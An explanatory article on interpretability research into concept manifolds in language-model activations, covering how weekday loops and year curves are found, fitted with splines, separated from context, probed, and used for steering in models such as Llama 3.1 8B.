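# Low-dimensional manifolds in neural network activations as intrinsic coordinates for concepts

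## What does it mean to say that a concept lies on a manifold?

A concept manifold is a curve or surface near which a neural network's internal activations lie as the value of a concept changes. In several large language models, activations for the seven weekdays lie in calendar order around a closed loop, and activations for the years of the twentieth century lie along an open curve. Such shapes are also called feature, representation or activation manifolds. Researchers study them as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. The open question is how far a position on the shape works as a coordinate for the concept, as a position on a thermometer's scale does for temperature.

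### Tokens, layers and activations

Much of this research uses Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a fixed vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters per token in English. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and then processes it through 32 layers.

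*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what the layers do with these vectors. Every token has a residual stream, a running vector that begins as the embedding. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention heads, which are components of a layer, move information from one token's stream to another's. The vector at a full stop can therefore carry information about a weekday near the start of the sentence.

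An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer for one token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a sentence of eight tokens produces 8 × 32 = 256 activations, or about a million numbers in all. The individual numbers mean little, because rotating all the activations together, along with every matrix that reads or writes them, would change the numbers but not the model's behavior. The rotation would preserve the arrangement of the activations relative to one another, so researchers look for shapes in that arrangement.

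Activations with 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly, but principal component analysis (PCA) can reduce them to fewer dimensions. It finds the direction along which a cloud of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Plots usually show two or three of these principal components. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, kept 64 for their calculations in Llama 3.1 8B.

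The other routine step is averaging. A concept value is one member of a concept's range, such as Tuesday for the weekday, and its centroid is the average of all activations that share that value. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, put each weekday into a set of sentence templates and averaged the activations over the templates, which gave seven centroids. Averaging removes much of the variation between sentences, but a plot of the seven centroids no longer shows how widely the activations spread around each one.

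The researcher also chooses which activations count as "Wednesday". Gupta and colleagues took theirs from the weekday token itself. Wurgaft and colleagues asked the model questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and grouped the activations by the correct answer. Their Wednesday centroid is therefore an average over prompts that need not contain the word "Wednesday".

### From directions to subspaces

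The older picture of concepts in activation space has no curves in it. The linear representation hypothesis, in the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular, holds that each feature of the input corresponds to a direction. An activation h is then a weighted sum,

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where W₁ is the fixed direction for one feature and x₁ is the strength with which that feature is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places among the concepts for which researchers have found directions. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features have directions, from a weak version, on which some do. One counterexample refutes the strong version. The weak version is so loose that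 Lee and colleagues doubt whether it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

Weekdays are a counterexample. With a single direction to work with, a network could put Monday at one end and Sunday at the other, but then the two would lie as far apart as possible although one follows the other. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore replaced the direction with a subspace:

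h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here f₁ is a short list of numbers instead of one number, and each number scales a direction given by the matching column of the matrix V₁. An ideal weekday circle needs two numbers, f = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = 360° × k/7 for day number k. When every f contains only one number, the formula reduces to the older one.

Engels and colleagues also set a condition for treating several dimensions as a single feature. The feature can be split into smaller ones if the numbers in f are statistically independent, or if parts of f are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent numbers, so by this test a position on a map may be two features rather than one. A circle can't be split this way, because the cosine of an angle leaves at most two possible values for its sine.

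Chris Olah responded to this work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the older definition had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second idea much deeper. It requires that features combine by addition, and that a stronger feature be a longer vector in the same direction. A loop can satisfy both requirements. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin, along which a value such as "Tuesday" gets weaker or stronger, and the rays together form a cone. Curved concept manifolds therefore refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they are compatible with features combining by addition.

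Under the additive picture, a few thousand dimensions also have to represent many more than a few thousand concepts. The usual explanation for how they can is superposition, in which a single activation represents many concepts at once as a sum of vectors. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, each active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of others. This interference is manageable if only a few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, one of which had to fit five features into two dimensions. On this account, a language model's activation at the word "Tuesday" is the sum of a point on the weekday loop and the vectors for everything else the model represents about the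 sentence.

### Curves, sheets and their dimensions

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, as a short piece of a smooth curve looks straight. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this formally for activations: each point on the manifold has a patch around it that can be mapped one to one, smoothly in both directions, to a region of ordinary k-dimensional space. The k numbers that the map assigns to an activation are its coordinates, and k is the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

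A point on a piece of wire can be located by one number, its distance along the wire from the left end, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1. Bending the wire changes neither that number nor the intrinsic dimension, but it can raise the linear dimension, which is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat subspace that contains the shape. The linear dimension is 1 for a straight wire, 2 for a wire bent flat on a table, and 3 for a coiled spring. In activation space it can be much higher, because a curve can bend into thousands of further directions. Bending can also bring points closer together in a straight line without shortening the path between them along the wire, as when the wire is bent into a horseshoe and its tips end up close together. The length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold is called the geodesic distance.

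No single number can vary continuously all the way round a closed loop, because an angle that rises to 360° has to drop back to 0°. The usual solution is to count angles modulo a full turn, so that 359° and 1° are 2° apart.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) suggest that a network represents even a concept as simple as the year along a curve because layers read the residual stream largely through weighted sums of its numbers. If the year z is represented along a straight line, a weighted sum can recover only z itself, rescaled or shifted. If the line also bends so that one direction tracks z² and another z³, weighted sums can produce any cubic polynomial in z. The extra linear dimensions give later layers more to compute with, while the intrinsic dimension stays at 1.

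Modell and colleagues define a concept that lies on a manifold as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, which mathematicians call a metric space. The set can be a single item, the branches of a tree, or a continuous range, and the distances between its values suggest a shape.

| Concept | Distance between two values | Expected shape | Intrinsic dimension | Lowest possible linear dimension |
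|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, on a circle | Time between them, the shorter way round the week | Closed loop | 1 | 2 |
| Year, from 1900 to 1999 | Difference in years | Open curve | 1 | 1 |
| Position on a map, as a plane | Straight-line distance | Sheet | 2 | 2 |

Both the set and the distance are the researcher's hypotheses. A researcher can treat the weekday as seven separate values or as a continuous week. A continuous match would turn the seven values into seven separate points and the continuous week into an unbroken loop. For places, the latitude and longitude directions in the survey by Lee and colleagues fit a flat sheet, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) lists geography in Llama 3.1 8B as a hierarchical tree. Its prompts gave a pair of coordinates and led up to the name of a country, which may have elicited political groupings more than distances.

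### The plots of 2024

Researchers had already found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found them for everyday concepts in language models trained on ordinary text. They clustered the directions of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and plotted what each cluster contained. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one cluster, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

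The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, which determined how far points were from the centre of the circle, so the full structure was closer to a cone. Around the rim, days clustered at the corners of a heptagon and months at the corners of a dodecagon, with no points in between.

Two-dimensional plots can also hide part of a shape. When Modell and colleagues redrew the Mistral data in three dimensions, the circles became loops that weave up and down through the third component. Engels and colleagues had described the GPT-2 years as a circular arrangement, but Modell and colleagues' three-dimensional plot shows a bent curve. In this literature, "circle" often means a closed loop that looks round in two dimensions. Olah had warned against seeing a clean shape in the leading components and dismissing the rest as noise,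 since the rest may be needed to get the distances right.

Later work widened the range of shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* lists lines for age and temperature in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a helix for years, and a bowl-shaped surface (a paraboloid) for colours.

### Reading activations and steering them

All of these plots show activations that the model produced without intervention. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text and records the activations at a chosen layer and token.

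Steering means changing an activation while the model runs to see how the output changes. Wurgaft and colleagues replace the activation at one layer with a chosen vector, then run the remaining layers as usual. The new vector can be another centroid, a point on the straight line between two centroids, or a point on a fitted curve. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is inside the weekday loop, where there are no recorded weekday activations.

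*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, demonstrates both methods on a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The researchers read the model's encodings of frames with the car in different places and found that they formed a string of points, with neighbouring places next to each other. They then fitted a curve to the points. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hillside in the predicted frames, while steering in a straight line between two places produced garbled images or made the car jump to a third place.

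Reading activations can establish a shape but cannot show that later layers use it. Steering can show an effect on the output, but it may give the network vectors that it would never produce, and the effect is then little evidence of how the network normally works.

### Four claims of rising strength

Saying that a concept lies on a manifold may mean any of four things. The most modest is that the manifold preserves the order and topology of the concept's values. Modell and colleagues state this as a continuous, one-to-one match between values and points on the manifold. For the concepts at issue here, the inverse is also continuous, so the match is a homeomorphism, which preserves connectedness and holes but not distances. For years, this means that 1950 lies between 1949 and 1951 on a curve with two ends. The seven weekdays, however, are isolated points, which are homeomorphic to any other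 seven points and form a loop only when someone connects them. One can still check whether each day's nearest neighbours are the day before and the day after.

A stronger claim is that the shape also preserves distances. The match is then an isometry, up to a choice of unit, so ten years take up the same length of curve in the 1910s as in the 1980s. A curve that keeps the years in order but stretches some decades more than others does not meet this condition. Modell and colleagues prove that the match is an isometry under a further assumption about how similarity between activations falls off with distance.

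The claim that a model computes with position is causal and needs its own evidence, because a model could pass both tests and never use the shape. Engels and colleagues found weekday circles in GPT-2, for example, yet the model answered only 8 of 49 questions like "two days from Monday" correctly. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the language model Qwen compares numbers using a linear representation even though the numbers lie on a curve. Computing with position does not strictly require equal distances, since a model could work with an unevenly spaced loop, but it does require more than having the shape.

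The most ambitious claim is that points between known values stand for intermediate values, which Gupta and colleagues call the continuous manifold assumption. Researchers draw a smooth curve through a finite number of centroids, so the shape of the curve between them depends on the method used to fit it. The curve would look just as smooth if the model had only seven separate states for the days of the week. Olah gave "midnight on Tuesday" as an example of supporting evidence, since an activation between those of Tuesday and Wednesday would suggest a continuous representation. Gupta and colleagues ask that the model produce such intermediate activations on natural input, and that these activations affect its behaviour as an intermediate value should.

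An intrinsic coordinate is a number that gives position along the manifold itself, such as an angle on a loop. Where the scale starts and which way it runs are arbitrary. Every curve has such coordinates, because distance can be measured along it, but *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* says only that its coordinates "may correspond" to factors that people can interpret. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic properties, which depend only on the manifold's shape, from extrinsic properties, which depend on how that shape sits in the surrounding space. Two networks can share the same intrinsic properties and still store a concept in entirely different activation values.

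To be a coordinate for the weekday, that angle has to be about the same for Tuesday in any sentence, and different for different days. Neighbouring angles have to represent neighbouring days, and if the angle is to measure time as well as order the days, equal turns have to represent equal stretches of time. Changing the angle has to change the model's output as changing the day would. Finally, an angle that falls between those of two neighbouring days has to represent something. If the weekday loop met every condition except the last, the angle would work like the pointer on a seven-way switch, which moves through the settings in a fixed order but indicates nothing when it is halfway between two of them.

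## How is a curve or surface fitted to activations the model produces on its own?

The weekday loop must be fitted before angles on it can be measured. Wurgaft and colleagues fit it by passing a smooth curve through the centroids, and several later papers reuse their method.

### From prompts to centroids

The procedure starts with questions that have one known answer. For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues combined all seven starting days with increments from one to seven, which gave 49 questions. They treated months the same way. The letter questions involve moving one or two places along the alphabet. The age questions give Alice's age and how many years older Bob is, and the answer is Bob's age.

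| Concept | Values | Prompts | Prompts per centroid | Type of curve | Coordinate of each centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 49 | 7 | Closed | Angle in the first two principal components |
| Months | 12 | 84 | 7 | Closed | Angle in the first two principal components |
| Letters C to Z | 24 | 48 | 2 | Open | Place in the alphabet |
| Ages 10 to 100 | 91 | 909 | 9 or 10 | Open | Place in numerical order |

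The weekday set is balanced because each answer occurs once with every starting day and once with every increment. The Wednesday and Thursday centroids therefore can't differ just because one set of prompts mentions Monday more often. The other sets lack this balance. March is the answer to questions starting in August through February, and April to those starting in September through March, so the two share six of their seven starting months. If the activations still contain some information about the starting month, this overlap alone will make neighbouring centroids similar and produce part of the loop. For ages, neighbouring answers share nine of their ten starting values.

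The researcher must then choose which token and layer to read the activations from. Wurgaft and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They say they chose a late layer because the model should have finished computing the concept's geometry by then. Gupta and colleagues' measurements on the same weekday prompts support this. At layer 2, they could recover the day from the last token only 12% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and accuracy did not pass 80% until layer 18. At the token that names the starting day, recovery was perfect from layer 2 onwards. A researcher who averaged the last-token activations at layer 2 would still get seven centroids and could draw a smooth loop through them, even though the day can't be recovered from that token there better than by guessing.

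Late layers also have a drawback. Gupta and colleagues expect them to represent the word the model is about to output, and expect early and middle layers to represent the day itself.

The shape can also change a great deal from layer to layer, so a concept manifold is always specific to a particular layer and token. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) applied the same method to ten time horizons, from one day to five hundred years, in seven language models. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the curve crosses itself at layer 2, is ordered and nearly straight by layer 16, and loops again by layer 34. They also divided each curve's length by the straight-line distance between its ends, which gives 1 for a straight line. This ratio started above 1.5 in early layers, fell towards 1 in the middle layers and rose slightly near the output.

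The researchers then reduce the activations to 64 principal components, computed over all of a task's prompts. This discards nothing for the weekdays, since 49 points can vary in at most 48 directions, or for the letters, which have only 48 prompts. Only the months and ages can lose any variation. The reduction matters more for steering, because it lets the researchers change those components and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

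Finally, averaging the activations in each group gives its centroid. Prompts are grouped by their correct answer, so the centroids include activations from any prompts the model answered wrongly. A letter centroid averages only two prompts, so it keeps more of the variation specific to each prompt than an age centroid does.

### A curve through the centroids

A cubic spline joins each centroid to the next with a separate piece. Along one piece, the activation is

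s = a + bt + ct² + dt³,

where t runs from 0 at the first centroid to 1 at the second, and a, b, c and d are vectors. Neighbouring pieces must have the same slope and the same second derivative where they meet, so the joins don't show.

For a loop through seven centroids, these conditions determine the curve completely. Seven pieces with four coefficients each have 28 unknowns in every dimension. Both ends of every piece must lie on a centroid, which gives 14 equations, and matching the slopes and second derivatives at the seven joins gives 14 more. The curve is a periodic spline because the last piece runs from Sunday back to Monday under the same rules.

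An open curve through seven centroids has six pieces and 24 unknowns but only 22 equations, because there is no adjoining piece to match at either end. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues use a natural spline, which supplies the two missing equations by setting the second derivative to zero at both ends, so the curve stops bending there.

Together the pieces define a map s(u), which turns an intrinsic coordinate u into an activation. In *MAxBench*, a benchmark of methods for locating concepts in activations, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) describe the coordinate as a piece number plus a fraction. If Monday is 0 and Wednesday is 2, then s(2.5) is halfway through the piece from Wednesday to Thursday, and coordinates from 6 to 7 cover the closing piece from Sunday to Monday. They note that the method works only for concepts with ordered values, such as days and years, so it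 can't be applied as it stands to a concept like animals.

Fitting the curve also requires assigning a coordinate to each centroid. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues used the known order of the values. For weekdays and months, they plotted the centroids in the first two principal components and used each one's angle around the origin. Gupta and colleagues spaced the seven days equally. In one of their prompt sets, neighbouring centroids were between 44° and 60° apart, compared with 51.4° for equal spacing. Using measured angles or equal spacing gives curves that pass through the same centroids but have slightly different shapes between them.

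A spline is fitted separately in each dimension, and every point on it is a weighted sum of the centroids, with weights that add up to one. A curve through seven centroids therefore stays inside the six-dimensional flat subspace that contains them. Gupta and colleagues fitted their curve in the full residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, but the same centroids and coordinates would have given the same curve in the reduced space. The curve also contains no information about the model beyond the seven centroids.

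An exact fit treats every centroid as free of error. Wurgaft and colleagues allowed for error when fitting a curve to activations from the small video model of a car in a valley, where the concept value, the car's position, is continuous. They divided the range of positions into 100 bins, averaged the activations in each occupied bin, and fitted a smoothing spline to the averages, giving less weight to bins with little data. The spline may miss the averages slightly so that it can be smoother.

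### Seven weekdays on a circle

Distances along the curve differ from straight-line distances. In an idealised case, the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, so neighbours are 360°/7, or about 51.4°, apart. Two days separated by an angle of θ radians are θ apart along the arc and 2 sin(θ/2) apart in a straight line. The midpoint of that line is cos(θ/2) from the centre.

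| Days apart | Straight-line distance | Distance along the arc | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 0.22 |

For neighbouring days, the arc and the straight line are almost the same length. Between Monday and Thursday, the arc is 38% longer, and the line's midpoint is much closer to the circle's centre than to the circle.

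A periodic spline through these seven points, with equally spaced coordinates, is almost indistinguishable from the circle. Halfway between two adjacent days, it lies 0.998 from the centre. A heptagon also passes through all seven points, but the midpoints of its sides lie only 0.90 from the centre. The points alone therefore don't determine which shape is right, and the spline is round because it is constructed to have no corners.

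### Placing a new activation on the curve

The map s(u) goes from a coordinate to an activation. Going the other way is easy for a centroid, whose coordinate is already known, but a new activation will almost never lie exactly on the curve. The usual answer is nearest-point projection, which assigns an activation h the coordinate of the closest point on the curve:

u*(h) = the value of u that minimises ‖h − s(u)‖.

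A computer can evaluate s at many closely spaced coordinates and pick the point closest to the activation. This splits the activation into a position along the curve and a displacement away from it. Gupta and colleagues used this split in one steering experiment, where they found the nearest point on the weekday spline, moved it part of the way towards the next day, and added the original displacement back.

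The coordinate assigned to an activation becomes unreliable near the middle of a loop. On a circle of radius 1, pushing an activation sideways by 0.1 changes its angle by about 6° if it starts on the circle, but by 45° if it starts 0.1 from the centre. At the exact centre, every point on the circle is equally close. If the loop is uneven, the nearest point to an activation near the centre tends to be on the part of the loop closest to the centre, regardless of the direction in which the activation lies.

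For sentences that name two possible days, Gupta and colleagues therefore compared directions instead. They drew a line from the centre of the ring to each point on it, chose the line that best aligned with the activation, and separately recorded how far along that line the activation lay.

Gupta and colleagues collected 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and projected the final activations onto the plane of the weekday ring. Activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while the centroids of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. Without a correction like this, a change of context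 can move an activation's nearest point on the ring to a different day.

### Sheets instead of curves

A concept with two intrinsic coordinates needs a surface. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with a task that has no natural meaning. They assigned nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the 25 places on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, each next to the last on the grid. The prompt never describes the grid, but after enough words the activations reflect it. The researchers averaged the activations at the last token by grid location and fitted a thin plate spline, the two-dimensional relative of the cubic spline. Its usual form is

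s(u) = a + Bu + Σ wᵢ φ(‖u − uᵢ‖), with φ(r) = r² log r.

The variable u is a pair of coordinates, such as row and column, and uᵢ is the pair for centroid i. The term a + Bu describes a flat sheet. Each vector wᵢ bends the sheet around location i, and fitting sets these vectors so that the surface passes through every centroid. Of all the smooth surfaces that do so, this one has the least bending energy, the integral of the squared second derivatives over the whole sheet. The name "thin-plate spline" comes from a thin metal plate held in place at a few points.

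A second task used a 9 × 9 cylinder, with one coordinate running along its length and the other wrapping around it. A thin plate spline doesn't close into a loop by itself, so Wurgaft and colleagues added copies of every centroid one full turn above and one full turn below its real angle. They also removed the spline's linear term in the angle, because that term would have a different value after a full turn.

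The researchers took each centroid's row and column from the true grid, so they supplied the two-dimensional layout, just as they had supplied the order in the one-dimensional case. The data determined how the sheet curved. The fitted grid bulged into roughly a hemisphere, which Wurgaft and colleagues attribute to the walk visiting inner places more often than edge places.

### Letting near neighbours define the shape

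Modell and colleagues estimated position along a manifold without specifying the order of the values in advance. They used individual activations for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, after a sparse autoencoder had isolated the part that represents years. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, the smallest number that kept the graph connected, and measured the distance between two activations as the length of the shortest path along the links.

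To test the order, they started from the average activation for 1900 and ranked the others by the length of the route to them through the graph. The ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.99 with the calendar, where 1 means identical order. This is evidence that the years lie in order, because the graph could have produced a different ranking. A spline fitted through the years from 1900 to 1999 can't provide that evidence, because the order is set before the fit.

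Routes through the graph can cut across the shape and so underestimate distances along it. On the ideal weekday circle, linking each day to its two nearest neighbours gives a route of 2.60 from Monday to Thursday, close to the true arc of 2.69. With four neighbours each, the route shrinks to 2.43. With six, every day is linked to every other, so the route is a straight line of 1.95 and the graph no longer represents the loop. In noisy data, a single stray link can create the same kind of short cut. Modell and colleagues warn of "enormous errors" from such short circuits and say that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand, which reintroduces human judgement about which points are neighbours.

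In the car model, pictures of the car at the wall on one side of the valley and at the goal on the other produce similar activations, so the points form a curve that almost closes on itself. A nearest-neighbour graph would probably add a stray link between the two ends. The spline of Wurgaft and colleagues keeps the ends apart along the curve because it uses the car's recorded position.

The graph also lacks a map s(u). It gives distances between recorded activations but doesn't define the activations between them, so it provides no continuous path for steering.

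### What the person fitting the curve decides

The person who fits a spline through labelled centroids chooses the order of the centroids, whether the curve closes, and the path it takes between them. The centroids for the seven days of the week, for example, can be joined into a loop in 360 ways, and a spline will run smoothly through them in any of these orders. Someone who entered the days alphabetically would still get a smooth closed curve with a usable coordinate along it, though the curve would cross itself several times.

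Gupta and colleagues guard against this by searching for the shortest closed tour of the centroids and checking that it follows the calendar. On the ideal circle, the calendar tour is 6.1 long when measured along straight segments, compared with 10.3 for the alphabetical tour. Every loop they fitted passed this check. Wurgaft and colleagues also take the order of weekdays and months from the activations, using angles, but this works only if the centroids already circle the origin in the first two principal components. For letters and ages, the order comes from the labels.

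Whether to close the curve is a separate decision. A periodic spline joins Sunday to Monday however far apart they are. A natural spline through the same seven points on the ideal circle would leave that gap open, making the distance from Sunday to Monday along the curve more than 5 instead of 0.90. Both curves pass through every centroid, so closure has to be tested separately from the quality of the fit.

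Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the weekday experiment, presents the curve, including the stretches between centroids, as a way to model seven clusters.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) object mainly that the method depends on the researcher, who must label the prompts and choose between an open and a closed curve before it can start. They instead train a small network to map activations into a new space, where straight-line distances are meant to match the differences between the model's output probabilities for a fixed list of words, such as the seven weekday names. This requires no label for each prompt, no order and no decision about closure, but someone still has to choose the list. From a few hundred facts in about 21 paraphrases each, they claim only that a useful low-dimensional approximation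 exists, not a true smooth manifold.

An exact spline passes through every centroid, so it leaves no errors to inspect. One way to test it is to remove Wednesday, fit the curve to the other six days, and measure the distance between s(u) at Wednesday's coordinate and the real Wednesday centroid. On the ideal circle, the periodic spline misses by 0.05, while the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Thursday misses by 0.38. If the spline did no better than the straight line on real centroids, there would be little reason to believe in its curvature. With 91 ages, the test needs a wider gap, such as a whole decade, because 49 and 51 are so close to 50 that almost any rule would predict it well.

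*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) sets up a similar problem with probe vectors, which are directions that a trained classifier uses to recognise a value. It estimates the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400 by several rules, including taking the straight-line average and following the surface of a sphere. At the halfway point, these two estimates have the same direction and differ only in length, so a test that compares only directions can't distinguish them. A rule that also uses the vectors for other values could give a different direction.

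A fitted curve can also be checked on new data. Gupta and colleagues used a third of their web excerpts to find the plane of the weekday ring and studied the ring in the remaining 32,799. A researcher can likewise fit a spline to the centroids of some prompts and check whether the centroids of the others fall near it, at the right coordinates. This test is harder to pass when the other prompts have new wording than when they come from a random split of the same templates.

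For weekdays, though, all of these checks compare the curve with activations for one of the seven named days. They cannot test whether the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday is correctly placed, because there is no centroid there to compare it with.

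## How is one concept separated from everything else in the same activation?

A centroid for Tuesday is useful only if averaging has removed everything except Tuesday, and that depends on which sentences the researcher averages over.

### When averaging removes the context

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes an activation as a sum of two terms:

x = φ(z) + η.

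The activation x is the sum φ(z) + η, where z is the concept value, φ(z) is the point on the concept manifold for that value, and η is the sum of the vectors for everything else. A researcher can record x and z but can't observe φ(z) and η separately. Adding a constant vector to φ and subtracting it from η moves the manifold without changing its shape or the activation, so its location is arbitrary. Modell centres it at zero.

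Averaging all the activations that share a value gives

E[x | z] = φ(z) + E[η | z].

If η is statistically independent of z, the last term is the same vector for every value, so the centroids are arranged exactly as the points on the manifold are. If η depends on z, the last term varies with the value and distorts the shape. Suppose that 80% of the sentences naming a working day mention work, compared with 20% of those naming Saturday or Sunday, and that a mention of work adds a vector v. The weekend centroids will then be displaced by 0.6v relative to the others. Even a model with no manifold for days of the week would produce two separate groups of centroids. This error is a bias, so collecting more text wouldn't reduce it.

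A researcher can make the weekday independent of its context by putting all seven days into the same sentences, as Gupta and colleagues did. The surrounding words then carry no information about which day it is. The activations may still not be sums of a part for the day and a part for the context, since "Sunday roast" and "Tuesday roast" differ by more than the day of the week. Many other concepts don't allow this substitution. A researcher can't move the release of "Bohemian Rhapsody" to 1995 and keep its genre, artist and reputation the same, and so has to assume that release year is independent of them in the data.

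### The Manifold Probe

An ordinary linear probe is a regression from activations to a quantity the researcher has chosen. For release years, it finds a direction w and a constant b that bring w·x + b as close as possible to the year, where x is the activation. A good fit gives little information about the manifold's shape, because the probe is fitted only to the year. If the manifold is a bent curve, other weighted sums of the activation's coordinates can recover other functions of the year, such as its square.

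Modell's Manifold Probe searches over target functions f(z) as well as the weights w. It finds the function that a weighted sum of the activation predicts best, then the next best, and so on. These functions reveal the manifold because, for any given w, the best f is the average of w·x + b over activations with value z. Under the additive model with independence, that average is w·φ(z) plus a constant. Each function the probe finds therefore shows how the manifold varies along some direction.

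To make the search manageable, the researcher builds f from a fixed set of simple functions:

f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + β₂h₂(z) + … + βₘhₘ(z).

Modell used cubic B-splines, which are smooth bumps that each cover a short stretch of the range. The probe then chooses f, w and b together to minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The sum measures how badly the readout predicts f. The λ_w term penalizes large weights, and the λ_f term penalizes functions that aren't smooth. Each f must have mean zero and variance one, since f = 0 would otherwise be a perfect solution. It must also be uncorrelated with the functions already found. Modell used the data to set the two penalties separately for each function.

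For fixed penalties, the whole problem has an exact solution. Let the rows of X be the n activations and the rows of H the values of the simple functions for the same examples, with the averages subtracted from both. The coefficients β then solve the generalized eigenvalue problem

Mβ = νΣβ, where M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and Σ = HᵀH/n.

The matrix A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ maps targets to the predictions a penalised regression would make from the activations, so I − A maps them to the residuals. S is the smoothness penalty in matrix form. Each eigenvector β defines a function, and its eigenvalue ν is that function's total penalised error, so the most predictable function has the smallest eigenvalue. Without penalties, ν/n would be the fraction of the function's variance that the readout does not explain.

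It remains to find the directions in which the manifold extends. For each function, the probe regresses the activations on f and gets a vector u, the average of f(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄), where x̄ is the mean activation. The estimated manifold is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

The best direction w for reading a concept often differs from the direction u in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose a concept moves activations along u = (1, 0), while a stronger, unrelated concept moves them along (0.6, 0.8). A readout along (1, 0) would respond to both. The readout w = (1, −0.75) does not respond to the unrelated concept, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, but still responds fully to movement along u. Because the two directions differ, a plot along the readout directions would distort the manifold. With both sets of vectors, the probe can also estimate φ(z) from a new activation x, with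 the context filtered out, by computing w·x + b for each function, multiplying it by the matching u, and adding up the results.

If the researcher allows only one function, the year itself, the first stage is an ordinary linear probe with a penalty on its weights. For weekdays, the simple functions could be seven on-off indicators, one for each day. If the researcher keeps all six uncorrelated functions that these allow, the estimated manifold is just the seven centroids, measured from the overall average. The Manifold Probe improves on plain averaging by ranking the functions, dropping unpredictable ones and smoothing over gaps in the data, but it depends on independence just as much as averaging does.

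### Release dates and places in Llama 2

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model with 32 layers, using data that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected for their work on representations of space and time. One set contained 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other contained 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell gave the model strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" or "Lake of the Ozarks" and recorded the activation at the last token of each. Modell fitted the probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half.

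At every layer, the most predictable function of time was very close to the year, so an ordinary probe would have found it too. The additional functions make the curve bend. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and three functions were much more predictable than the rest at every layer. A flat map would have only two, so the fitted sheet curves into at least one more dimension. For both concepts, predictability rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

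Rotating the functions among themselves leaves the manifold unchanged, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. Modell used a standard method, Varimax, to find a rotation in which each function is near zero over most of its domain. After this rotation, the top five time functions at layer 16 picked out different periods, and weighted sums could approximately separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Many of the top 32 place functions were concentrated on single states.

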